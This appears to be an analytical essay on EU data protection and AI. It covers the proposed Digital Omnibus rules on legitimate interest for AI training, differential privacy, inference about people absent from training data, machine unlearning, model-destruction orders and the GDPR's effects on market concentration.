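In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. The Court of Justice left the same ground open to SNCF Connect.

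The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health or political views, that end up in training sets. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes these as data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid". The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data as well. Its proposed safeguards for AI training included data minimization in the choice of sources and an unconditional right to object.

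The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were sceptical at first. A draft from 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the governments agreed on a position that includes the rule again, now as Article 88bis.

#### What the Council agreed

The Council's text allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Whatever legal basis a company uses, it must take protective measures and respect the right to object under the GDPR's existing Article 21. That right is weaker than the Commission's version because people must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds for continuing.

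The exception for sensitive data covers only data that get into a training set incidentally. A company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If it cannot delete them for technical reasons, it must keep them from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. This is more concrete than the general duty of minimization, but a company that searches less thoroughly will probably have less to delete.

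The governments kept the existing definition of personal data instead of adopting the Commission's change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection supervisor had warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". But under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people the data describe. The data would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can.

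This could be a large exception, because AI agents are already good at identifying people from records without names. The Council wants the European Data Protection Board to explain how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice. The size of the exception would depend largely on whether that guidance requires companies to retest their data as models improve.

#### noyb's objection

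noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), it would generally put AI companies' commercial interests above people's fundamental rights. Companies could train on chats and social media posts from decades ago, including those of people who were never their customers. noyb also says that the references to protective measures and the right to object add nothing, since these duties apply already.

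noyb is probably right about the safeguards, but its claim that training would automatically be lawful is more doubtful. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because this is part of the legitimate interest test itself. Even so, a regulator would find it harder to argue that large-scale training generally fails this test if the GDPR named AI training as something that can pass it.

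#### The case for the change

Many companies already rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and supporters of the proposal want to make that practice more legally secure. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the Commission's proposals "welcome clarifications" and sees no fundamental reversal of policy. One draft from the Council presidency put the rule only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore argued that an explicit statement in the GDPR would have created more legal certainty. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the presidency, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation.

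These arguments have some merit. A small developer that cannot afford a dispute with several regulators may give up a harmless project because the law is unclear. But *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a June commentary on the Commission's version, predicts little practical benefit, because the outcome would still depend on what data a company uses, why, and with what risks. If that is right, the proposal would give supporters less certainty than they hope for and noyb less reason to worry.

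The amendment concerns the legal basis for training, which is separate from minimization. A developer that relied on legitimate interest would still have to limit personal data to what the training requires. For a general-purpose model, that limit remains as unclear as before.

#### What happens next

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. However, noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany reportedly objected mostly to other parts of the package, such as those on cookie banners and trade secrets.

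The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them by their effect on privacy. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result, so any of the AI provisions could still change or disappear.

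### Could these rules stop a surveillance model?

A stopping rule doesn't restrict what a model is for. If a transit operator had lawful authority to train a model that spots union organisers, the learning curve would show how many passengers' journeys it needed before it should stop. The operator could comply fully with the rule and still build an efficient surveillance tool. Purpose limitation is a bigger obstacle, because passengers provided their journey data to pay fares.

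The GDPR's rules on sensitive data are another obstacle for companies. To learn how organisers travel, a model would normally need examples of passengers known to be organisers. Trade union membership is sensitive data under the GDPR, and the Council's exception would not help a company that collected it on purpose. A European company would therefore have trouble training this model lawfully without the passengers' explicit consent.

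The Omnibus would not directly give public authorities new powers, because they cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their official tasks. But their own legislature can give them a legal basis for processing personal data, and the GDPR does not cover national security.

Governments also do not have to train a model themselves. OpenAI built GPT-4 as a general-purpose product, and in 2023 it could already infer people's traits from their comments. Under either reading of minimization, a developer can defend training a model to understand ordinary writing, since translation and customer service require it. A user can then ask the same model which of a thousand messages come from someone organising a strike. A stricter European rule might delay such a model or remove some people's data from it, but a government could download an open-weight model trained elsewhere.

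## What can a model infer about people whose data it never had?

A person who refuses every survey and opts out of AI training can still be predictable, because other people took part. Once a model has learned how those people's habits relate to their politics, health or income, an operator can apply it to anyone whose habits the operator knows.

A model can memorize particular training records, which someone can later extract. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including one with a person's name, address and phone number. A model can also generalize, which means it learns patterns that hold for people who were not in the training data. Limits on personal data can greatly reduce memorization but have much less effect on generalization.

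### With and without one person's record

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, one with Anna's medical record and one without it. If only the first version can recite her diagnosis, it has memorized her record. If both versions predict that she probably has diabetes because she resembles other people who have it, they are generalizing.

Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical guarantee. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise that allowing the use of your data will make essentially no difference to you. Take a procedure M that turns a dataset into some output, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

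Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change them. If ε is 0.1, an outcome that has a 10% chance without Anna's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. If ε is 1, the chance could rise to 27%. A smaller ε protects Anna better but makes the results less accurate.

A survey can achieve this with coins. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On tails they tell the truth. On heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can conclude much from one person's "yes". But if the true answer is yes for 10% of the population, about 30% will say "yes",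 and the researcher can work back to the 10%. Developers can train models on a similar principle by capping how far each record can change the model and then adding noise.

Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premiums of a smoker who took no part in it. The smoker may also benefit, if the finding persuades him to quit. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak of his information, because the study would have affected him in the same way whether or not he was in it.

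That is a reasonable definition of privacy, and no useful study could promise much more. But the smoker still pays the higher premium. If a government used a similar finding to identify its opponents, it would not help them that the researchers had perfectly protected every participant.

### A million volunteers

Suppose a million volunteers tell a polling company which party they support and which pages they follow online. One in ten supports the opposition. Of these 100,000 supporters, 45% follow a satirical magazine, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among the volunteers, the magazine therefore has 45,000 followers who support the opposition and 45,000 who do not.

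Now the company learns that Boris, who never took part, follows the magazine. If he is like the volunteers, the probability that he supports the opposition has risen from 10% to 50%. The calculation is easiest in odds. Boris starts at 1 to 9, and following the magazine is nine times as common among supporters as among others. This number, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds:

1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%

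Suppose Boris also shows two other signals, such as listening to a particular podcast and living in a particular district, each three times as common among supporters. If the signals are independent of one another within each group, the odds become

1/9 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 9, or 90%

The company has never had an answer from Boris about politics.

Collecting data from fewer volunteers barely weakens this inference. When a poll estimates a share of about 50%, its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people. That is 0.05 percentage points for a million people and 0.16 for 100,000. The estimate for the magazine uses only its followers, so its error is larger, at 0.17 points with a million volunteers and 0.53 with 100,000. Even with 1,000 volunteers, about 90 of whom would follow the magazine, the error would be only about five points.

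A small dataset is a bigger obstacle when the trait is rare. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a banned sect, 100,000 volunteers will include about ten members, too few to learn much about their habits. Rarity also makes the inference weaker. For a trait held by one person in 1,000, the same three signals would raise the probability that someone has it to only 7.5%. Strict limits on training data may therefore protect very small groups, even though they do little to protect a large opposition.

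The company would also miss most opposition supporters if it acted only on people who showed all three signals. In a city with a million residents like the volunteers, 4,500 people would show all three, and 4,050 of them would support the opposition. The company would miss nearly 96,000 other supporters. A real model would find more of them because it would use many more signals and score everyone. But signals often overlap, and volunteers may differ from people who refuse, so its scores could be less reliable than the arithmetic suggests.

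Before the 2016 US election, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried to infer Facebook users' personalities from the pages they liked. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook app with a personality quiz, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that this involved the data of up to 87 million people. A model built from the quiz answers and the quiz-takers' page likes could then score friends who had never taken the quiz. There is little good evidence that the scores changed many votes.

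### Why refusing alone does little

Economists call a transaction's effect on outsiders an externality. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied the externality that arises when one person's data reveal something about another. *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) restates their example of a platform that wants information about two users.

In a simple example, a platform has two users, Clara and Dana, and values what it can learn about each of them at 1. Clara values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells her data. Dana values hers at 10, so she would normally refuse. But if they are so alike that Clara's data reveal nearly everything about Dana, Dana has almost no privacy left to protect and may as well sell her data too, for next to nothing. Dana's data also reveal nearly everything about Clara, so Clara can't charge much either. The platform gains 2 and pays almost nothing, while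 the two women lose privacy they valued at 10.5.

A low price for personal data is weak evidence that people do not care about privacy. The price may be low only because others have already given most of the information away.

How much a firm can learn about someone from other people's data depends on what they have in common. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, define the data externality as the effect on one consumer of the others sharing their data. In one extreme case they consider, all consumers want the same thing, and each person's data are a slightly inaccurate measure of it. With enough consumers, a firm learns almost as much without one person's data as with them. If the measurements are accurate enough, that person is worse off because the others shared.

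In the opposite case, people's preferences are unrelated, but the same error affects everyone's data. If all fitness trackers added 1,000 steps a day, for example, other people's step counts would reveal nothing about how far Dana walked. They would be useful only if the firm also had Dana's count, because it could then use the others to estimate the error and subtract it. Refusing to share her data protects Dana completely in this case, but hardly at all when everyone is alike. Political views and health are somewhere in between, and these models can't show where. The European travel-tracking company's predictions hardly suffered when it could no longer observe one consumer in eight, which suggests that shopping is closer to the case where refusal does little.

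#### Viljoen's argument about data rights

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) that technology companies collect data mainly for insights about populations, and much less to learn about a particular person. She distinguishes a vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects the data, from horizontal relations among people who share relevant traits. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of uploading a photo of a new dog to Instagram, which creates a vertical relation with the platform.

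Viljoen uses herself as an example in the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*. She might agree to let Google collect her data, under ideal conditions of consent or even for a wage. Google could then use what it learned about her to profile other people who share her traits, such as being a woman, a millennial and a cat lover who lets her phone battery die, even though those people never agreed to it. Rights to consent, to be paid or to delete one's own data concern only the relation between a person and whoever collects their data, so they miss what she considers the point of collecting data in the digital economy, which is to put people into ["population-based relations with one another"]. She wants democratic institutions to decide which of these relations are acceptable.

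Her argument is stronger against consent than against data minimization. A minimization rule binds a company regardless of what its users agree to, so it can reduce the data on everyone at once. But the polling company would have to lose well over nine tenths of its volunteers before its inference about Boris became much less accurate. Democratic control also has a weakness when the government is the threat, because an elected majority may be willing to profile a minority.

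### Is a trained model personal data?

If a trained model contains personal data, people may have a right to see or erase the data about them in it, and the GDPR applies to anyone who stores or shares the model. Otherwise, these rights and duties apply only to the training data.

Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, so a name such as "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely tokens are to follow one another in different contexts. The regulator argued that these probabilities describe language and do not refer to any particular Mia Müller. It accepted that attackers have made some models reproduce training data, but said such attacks may not count under the GDPR's test for whether a person is identifiable,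 because they take so much work and may be illegal. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

On Hamburg's reading, people cannot demand that a developer erase them from the model itself, although they can make claims about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On the same reading, a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a comparison of the two positions by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that on the opposite view a company must first check how the developer trained the model, which would take considerable effort.

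Hamburg's argument about tokens is hard to accept. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a computer stores every text as numbers, and that a JPEG photograph is unreadable without software. They cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. Larger models memorize more, as do models trained on the same text repeatedly. Nolte and colleagues conclude that some models are themselves personal data, and that the right to erasure extends to them. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has also stated that models can reproduce personal information verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data*, takes a position between Hamburg's and that of Nolte and colleagues. It argues that the prompt is what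 identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use in a particular application.

The EU's regulators jointly concluded in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that each regulator should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could obtain data about the people in its training set, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries. The developer has to provide evidence for this.

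#### People outside the training data

None of these positions helps Boris much. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about people outside the training data, but its test of anonymity considers only the people in that data. A model that could not reproduce any volunteer's answers would pass the test, however well it predicted other people's politics.

The EDPB made this explicit in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are a draft, and the public could comment on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In one example, a bank's anonymised records of old loans show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank uses this pattern to rate a new applicant as high risk. The old records can still be anonymous, because the inference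 about the applicant does not depend on the applicant's own data being among them.

The guidelines suggest telling such cases apart by removing a person's records from the original data, repeating the anonymisation and checking whether the inference still works. Differential privacy relies on a similar comparison, though the board sets no value for ε.

Under the guidelines, an inference about an identifiable person is that person's personal data, even if it came from anonymous information. For example, "Connor likes green" is personal data, while "Green is a popular colour" is not. The bank therefore needs a legal basis to use its conclusion about the applicant and must follow the GDPR's other principles. Some scholars have proposed a stronger right to challenge such inferences.

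The EDPB's opinion makes a similar distinction. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make later uses unlawful. The GDPR still covers any personal data that someone enters into the model afterwards. The board also says that a regulator can act on the original breach and, if the case is serious enough, could order the developer to erase the model. Without an erasure order, a company might pay a fine for unlawful training and keep most of what it gained.

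### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting the training records after training does not change the model. Retraining it without one person's record changes it very little. If one opposition supporter who follows the magazine withdrew from the poll, 44,999 of the remaining 89,999 followers would be supporters, and the estimate would fall from 50% to 49.9994%.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, but for a large model this can cost many millions of dollars. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2019. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each part and combines their answers. If one person withdraws, the developer retrains only the small model that used their record. With a million records in 20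 equal parts, that means retraining on at most 50,000 records. The combined models may be less accurate than one model trained on everything.

Other methods change the finished model directly. Nolte and colleagues used an editing technique to change the US president's surname stored in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. The edited model gave the new name in response to the targeted prompt, and its answer to an unrelated prompt stayed the same, but a related prompt still produced the old name. A developer who tests only the targeted prompt could therefore believe a fact is gone when other prompts still retrieve it. Many companies instead filter a chatbot's answers, which hides information from ordinary users but leaves it in the model.

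Better unlearning techniques would not solve the problem for Boris. Unlearning succeeds when the model behaves as if a person had never been in the training data, and a model trained without that person would make the same prediction about Boris. Even a mass withdrawal might not prevent the prediction. If 99% of the opposition supporters left the poll, the company could still estimate from the remaining 1,000 that about 45% of supporters follow the magazine, with a standard error of 1.6 points. It could take the overall share of supporters from election results. The main risk to the estimate would be that the supporters who stayed were not typical.

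#### Orders to destroy models

Destroying the model removes the patterns as well as the records. The US FTC first ordered this in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had already gone bankrupt. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data Cambridge Analytica had illegally collected from Facebook users.

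The next order was against a working business, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to destroy within 90 days any models or algorithms developed even partly with the illegally collected data. According to the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, one commissioner called this an important change of course because the FTC had previously let violators keep technology that gained much of its value from "ill-gotten data".

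An order to delete a model threatens a company more than many fines do. A developer that could lose a whole model over one unlawful source has good reason to check every source before training. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of these orders, describes how other regulators and litigants have since asked for the same remedy in a growing range of cases.

But a destruction order is based on how a company obtained its data, and the company can usually obtain other data lawfully. If the polling company had to destroy its model because it had misled its million volunteers, it could recruit 10,000 new volunteers honestly. The new estimate for the magazine would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the company could soon make nearly the same prediction about Boris. An order also can't recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. And the FTC has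 no power over federal agencies.

The FTC may also use the remedy less in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that in 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. The same day, the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, which agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

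### The model still needs facts about its target

In Dwork and Roth's example, the smoker's premium rises only "if the insurer knows he smokes". The polling company likewise needs to know what Boris follows, what he listens to or where he lives. Without any of these facts, its model can only give him the same 10% as everyone else.

| What the company knows about Boris | Probability that he supports the opposition |
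|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The podcast | 25% |
| The magazine | 50% |
| The magazine and the podcast | 75% |
| The magazine, the podcast and the district | 90% |

A rule that kept the company from learning about the magazine would lower the company's estimate from 90% to 50%, even if it still knew about the podcast and the district. Cutting the number of volunteers by nine tenths made the estimate for the magazine uncertain by only about half a percentage point. Lawmakers can therefore limit what an operator can infer about people far more by restricting data about the targets than by restricting the training data.

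However, the restriction has to be broad, because Boris may also leave many weak signals, such as the shops he uses or the hours he keeps. Eleven independent signals, each one and a half times as common among supporters as among non-supporters, would also raise the probability that he is a supporter from 10% to about 90%.

The rule's effect also depends on whether it applies to everyone. Suppose people can choose to hide the pages they follow, and 30% of opposition supporters do so but only 10% of others. Because supporters are three times as likely to hide the list, a hidden list raises the probability that a person supports the opposition from 10% to 25%. If the law forbids the company to collect anyone's list, the company can infer nothing from a missing one. This is an advantage of data minimization over individual opt-outs, which can expose the people who most need them.

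European law does cover the facts about a target that a company enters into a model, but a proposed change may make them easier to use. Cornelißen notes that the Council's proposed rule on legitimate interest covers operating an AI system as well as developing one. The company could therefore cite the rule for the facts it enters about Boris as well as for the volunteers' data.

#### Cameras and public posts

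Limits on stored records protect people's past better than their present, much of which an operator with cameras can observe for itself.

A face alone is probably a weak signal of politics. In 2021 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that software shown the faces of one liberal and one conservative correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, partly because age, sex and ethnicity are related to political views. A signal of about that strength would raise the probability that someone supports the opposition from 10% to roughly 20%. But a camera also shows where people go. If 5% of opposition supporters and 0.1% of other people enter a party meeting, a single sighting there raises the probability from 10% to about 85%. The operator needs no old records for this, only a way to identify the person from their face.

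A short retention limit helps only if the system cannot use the picture before the limit expires. Even New Hampshire's three-minute limit leaves enough time to do that, since a computer can run a model on a picture in less than a second. The state's law protects drivers because it also restricts what the police may check the plates against. A rule that limited how long cameras kept their pictures, but not the results, would allow the system to score everyone who passed and keep a list of the scores.

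Public posts can supply even more. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of websites, for generative AI, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The EDPB's 2024 opinion had already suggested that developers leave out especially sensitive websites and let people object before collection begins. Such measures can keep a person's posts out of a training set, but an official who wants an assessment of one critic can still paste that critic's page into a model that was not trained on it. A critic who posts nothing may still appear in a friend's photograph of a rally.

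## Do the rules weaken the largest companies or help them?

AI Now expects strict minimization to remove the data advantage of companies such as Google and Meta. Hoofnagle and colleagues predicted that the GDPR would favor companies that deal directly with consumers over outside advertising firms, and would encourage companies to use data in-house instead of sharing them. Almost everyone who uses the internet has some relationship with Google, so Google can ask them for consent directly. An advertising firm that few people have heard of needs websites to ask on its behalf. Compliance also has fixed costs, since a lawyer's advice on the GDPR costs about the same whether a company has ten thousand customers or ten million.

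The two predictions are about different flows of data. AI Now mostly addresses data that one company combines across its own services, while Hoofnagle and colleagues compare that company with firms that get their data from others. A law could restrict one flow without restricting the other. The GDPR applies to both, but most of the evidence from its first years concerns data that pass between companies.

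### Websites after May 2018

When someone opens a news site, their browser usually also contacts outside companies (vendors) that sell the site's advertising, count its visitors or host its videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made their software appear to be in France.

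The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. Two companies with half the market each give an index of 5,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each give 100. The table shows changes from the period just before the GDPR took effect.

| | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website, all kinds | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
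| Vendors per website, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all kinds | +17% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

Websites dropped small vendors and kept large ones. Sites that had used both Google's main advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6% among the others. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen.

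Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. Google's market share rose by 0.4 percentage points in advertising, from 27.1%, and by 1.4 points in visitor statistics, from 39.4%. It fell slightly in video. Across all its services, Google gained 0.3 points, while Johnson and colleagues found a gain of about three points in the first week. The gains may differ partly because Peukert's main data came from servers in California, and websites did not have to treat American visitors the same as French ones. Peukert's figure also covers six months, during which much of the early change wore off.

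The effect on vendors was therefore mostly short-lived, except in advertising. Tracking in mobile apps hardly became more concentrated either. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the concentration index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.112 in 2017 to 0.115 in 2020. With more weight given to popular apps, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067.

The effect on websites themselves lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 6,387 sites and estimated that the GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.9% after three months and 10% after eighteen. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, though nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. A related paper, *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), found that concentration among websites rose most in the first three to nine months but remained elevated after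 a year and a half.

### Apps, investors and small firms

Small developers seem to have suffered more than small vendors. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 to estimate that the GDPR made about a third of the available apps disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so the market lost some apps that people would have liked, as well as many that would have had few users.

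The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, so the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the store at the time could also account for part of the drop. But their survey of 650 German developers suggests that the GDPR caused at least some of it. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

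Investors became more cautious too. Jia and colleagues found that monthly venture capital deals for data-related companies in the EU fell by about 31% relative to similar companies elsewhere, according to a summary by INFORMS, an American research society. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reports a 19% relative fall in financing rounds with American but no European investors in the European industries most exposed to the rules. Both effects could protect incumbents such as Google by leaving fewer start-ups with the funding to challenge them.

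The review *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente which found that the GDPR lowered technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller firms more. The review also points out that company accounts record the costs of privacy law but not the benefits to the people it protects. Studies of company profits therefore cannot show whether the GDPR was worth its cost. That cost is also a poor explanation for Europe's lag behind the United States in technology. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, as cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), attributes the lag far more to weak capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and labour rules.

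### Minimization, consent or fear of fines

Johnson and colleagues compared sites that had installed a consent tool or similar privacy software with sites that had not, and the concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups. Consent boxes therefore do not explain the concentration among website vendors. Website owners had decided which vendors to keep before visitors made any choice.

Peukert and colleagues suggest that liability influenced those decisions. A website can share responsibility for what a vendor does with its visitors' data, so an owner who cannot check every vendor has reason to use fewer of them and to prefer those with good lawyers. A company that keeps data within its own services avoids much of this risk. Purpose limitation should also restrict how the company uses data internally, but outsiders cannot easily see that use, while anyone with the right software can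 see which vendors a website contacts.

Uncertainty about fines probably mattered too. The maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide turnover, so sites with few European visitors risked the same percentage of their turnover for much less European business. These sites cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. Regulators issued no major fines over website tracking until December 2020, long after sites had returned to their earlier number of vendors. Johnson and colleagues caution that the use of vendors had been growing for years, so weak enforcement may explain only part of the rebound. In the study of website visits, the losses grew with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline.

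These studies do not isolate the effect of the minimization rule, because the GDPR introduced or strengthened many duties on the same day. Their closest measure of minimization is the fall in vendors per website, which meant that each visitor's data went to fewer companies. Concentration rose because of how websites chose among vendors under a vague law. A precise rule, such as a fixed number of days before deletion, might favour large firms less, because a small firm could follow it without guessing how a regulator will interpret "necessary".

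### Evidence from AI companies

Studies of AI companies are fewer and weaker. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (*GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, 2020) surveyed AI start-ups and found that those with European customers were more likely to create a new job or reassign resources to handle GDPR. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says in *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* that the law has also led start-ups to delete valuable training data.

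Studies disagree on whether the GDPR reduced AI patenting. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, a summary of academic research by the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, reports 10.8% fewer AI patents in countries under the GDPR, relative to other countries. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis (Rydfors, 2025), compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant effect, but with so few countries it could easily have missed a moderate one. Patent counts also do not show whether large companies gained or lost relative to small ones.

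### Combining data inside one company

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, directly restricted the internal flow of data. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook, now Meta, from combining Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp or outside websites unless the user separately agreed. Meta could not make agreement a condition of using Facebook. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data, as quoted by PYMNTS, a financial news site. In an ordinary divestiture a company has to sell part of its business, but here Meta could keep all its services as long as it separated their data.

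Meta appealed, and the dispute lasted until October 2024. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), users can now decide which Meta services to connect and whether Meta may add data from other websites. Meta may still temporarily combine everyone's data for security purposes.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, extends the same idea. Article 5(2) forbids these "gatekeepers" from combining personal data across services without valid consent. In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to pay for ad-free Facebook and Instagram or to agree to personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined the company €200 million. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, users had no equivalent service that used less of their data, and could not freely consent to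 the combination.

Meta has appealed, but it agreed to offer users a clearer choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data and sharing less (European Commission, 2025). Meta says its less personalised advertising uses 90% less data, according to PPC Land. Under the threat of further penalties, Meta had earlier made changes that BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, calls "minor".

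Both the German ban and the DMA rule let Meta combine the data of users who consent. In *Schrems*, by contrast, the Court of Justice applied data minimization even to users who had agreed to personalised advertising. A limit on combining data across services would weaken the largest platforms more if users could not waive it.

### Old data and exemptions for small firms

A limit on new collection can protect a company that already has plenty of data. Suppose two online shops each have a prediction error rate of 40% divided by the square root of the number of records they hold, in thousands. The older shop has 400,000 records and the newcomer has none. If a new law lets each shop collect 50,000 records a year, then after one year the older shop's error rate is 1.9% and the newcomer's is 5.7%. The newcomer would need eight years to collect what its rival had at the start. If both shops also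 had to delete records after a year, both would have an error rate of 5.7%. Storage limitation can thus remove an incumbent's head start, though the older shop's customers would get worse predictions.

The GDPR applied to data that companies already held, so it did not formally give incumbents this advantage. But the German settlement was less strict, since users who had already agreed to let Meta combine their data received a prominent notice with links to the new settings, and it was up to them to withdraw that agreement. A company may also keep a model it trained on old records before deleting them.

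Exempting small firms would reduce their fixed cost of compliance, but the GDPR has no general size threshold, as Jiménez Hernández notes in a presentation. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put compliance costs at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. If a large company has a hundred times the revenue of a smaller one but pays only about forty times as much to comply, compliance takes a larger share of the smaller one's revenue.

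However, a small company can hold a dangerous amount of data. Clearview has billions of images of faces, and Cambridge Analytica, with a tiny fraction of Facebook's staff, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. California's privacy law exempts businesses below a certain revenue, but it still covers those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A threshold based on the number of people in a company's database is better suited to limiting power than one based on the size of its staff.

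### Data compared with computing power and staff

In the revised version of their study of cloud customers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. They attribute only 23% of firms' spending on producing information to data and the rest to computing, so they estimate that the cost of producing information rose by just 3.9%. Total production costs rose by about 0.6% in software and less in other industries. The study excludes multinationals such as Google and Meta.

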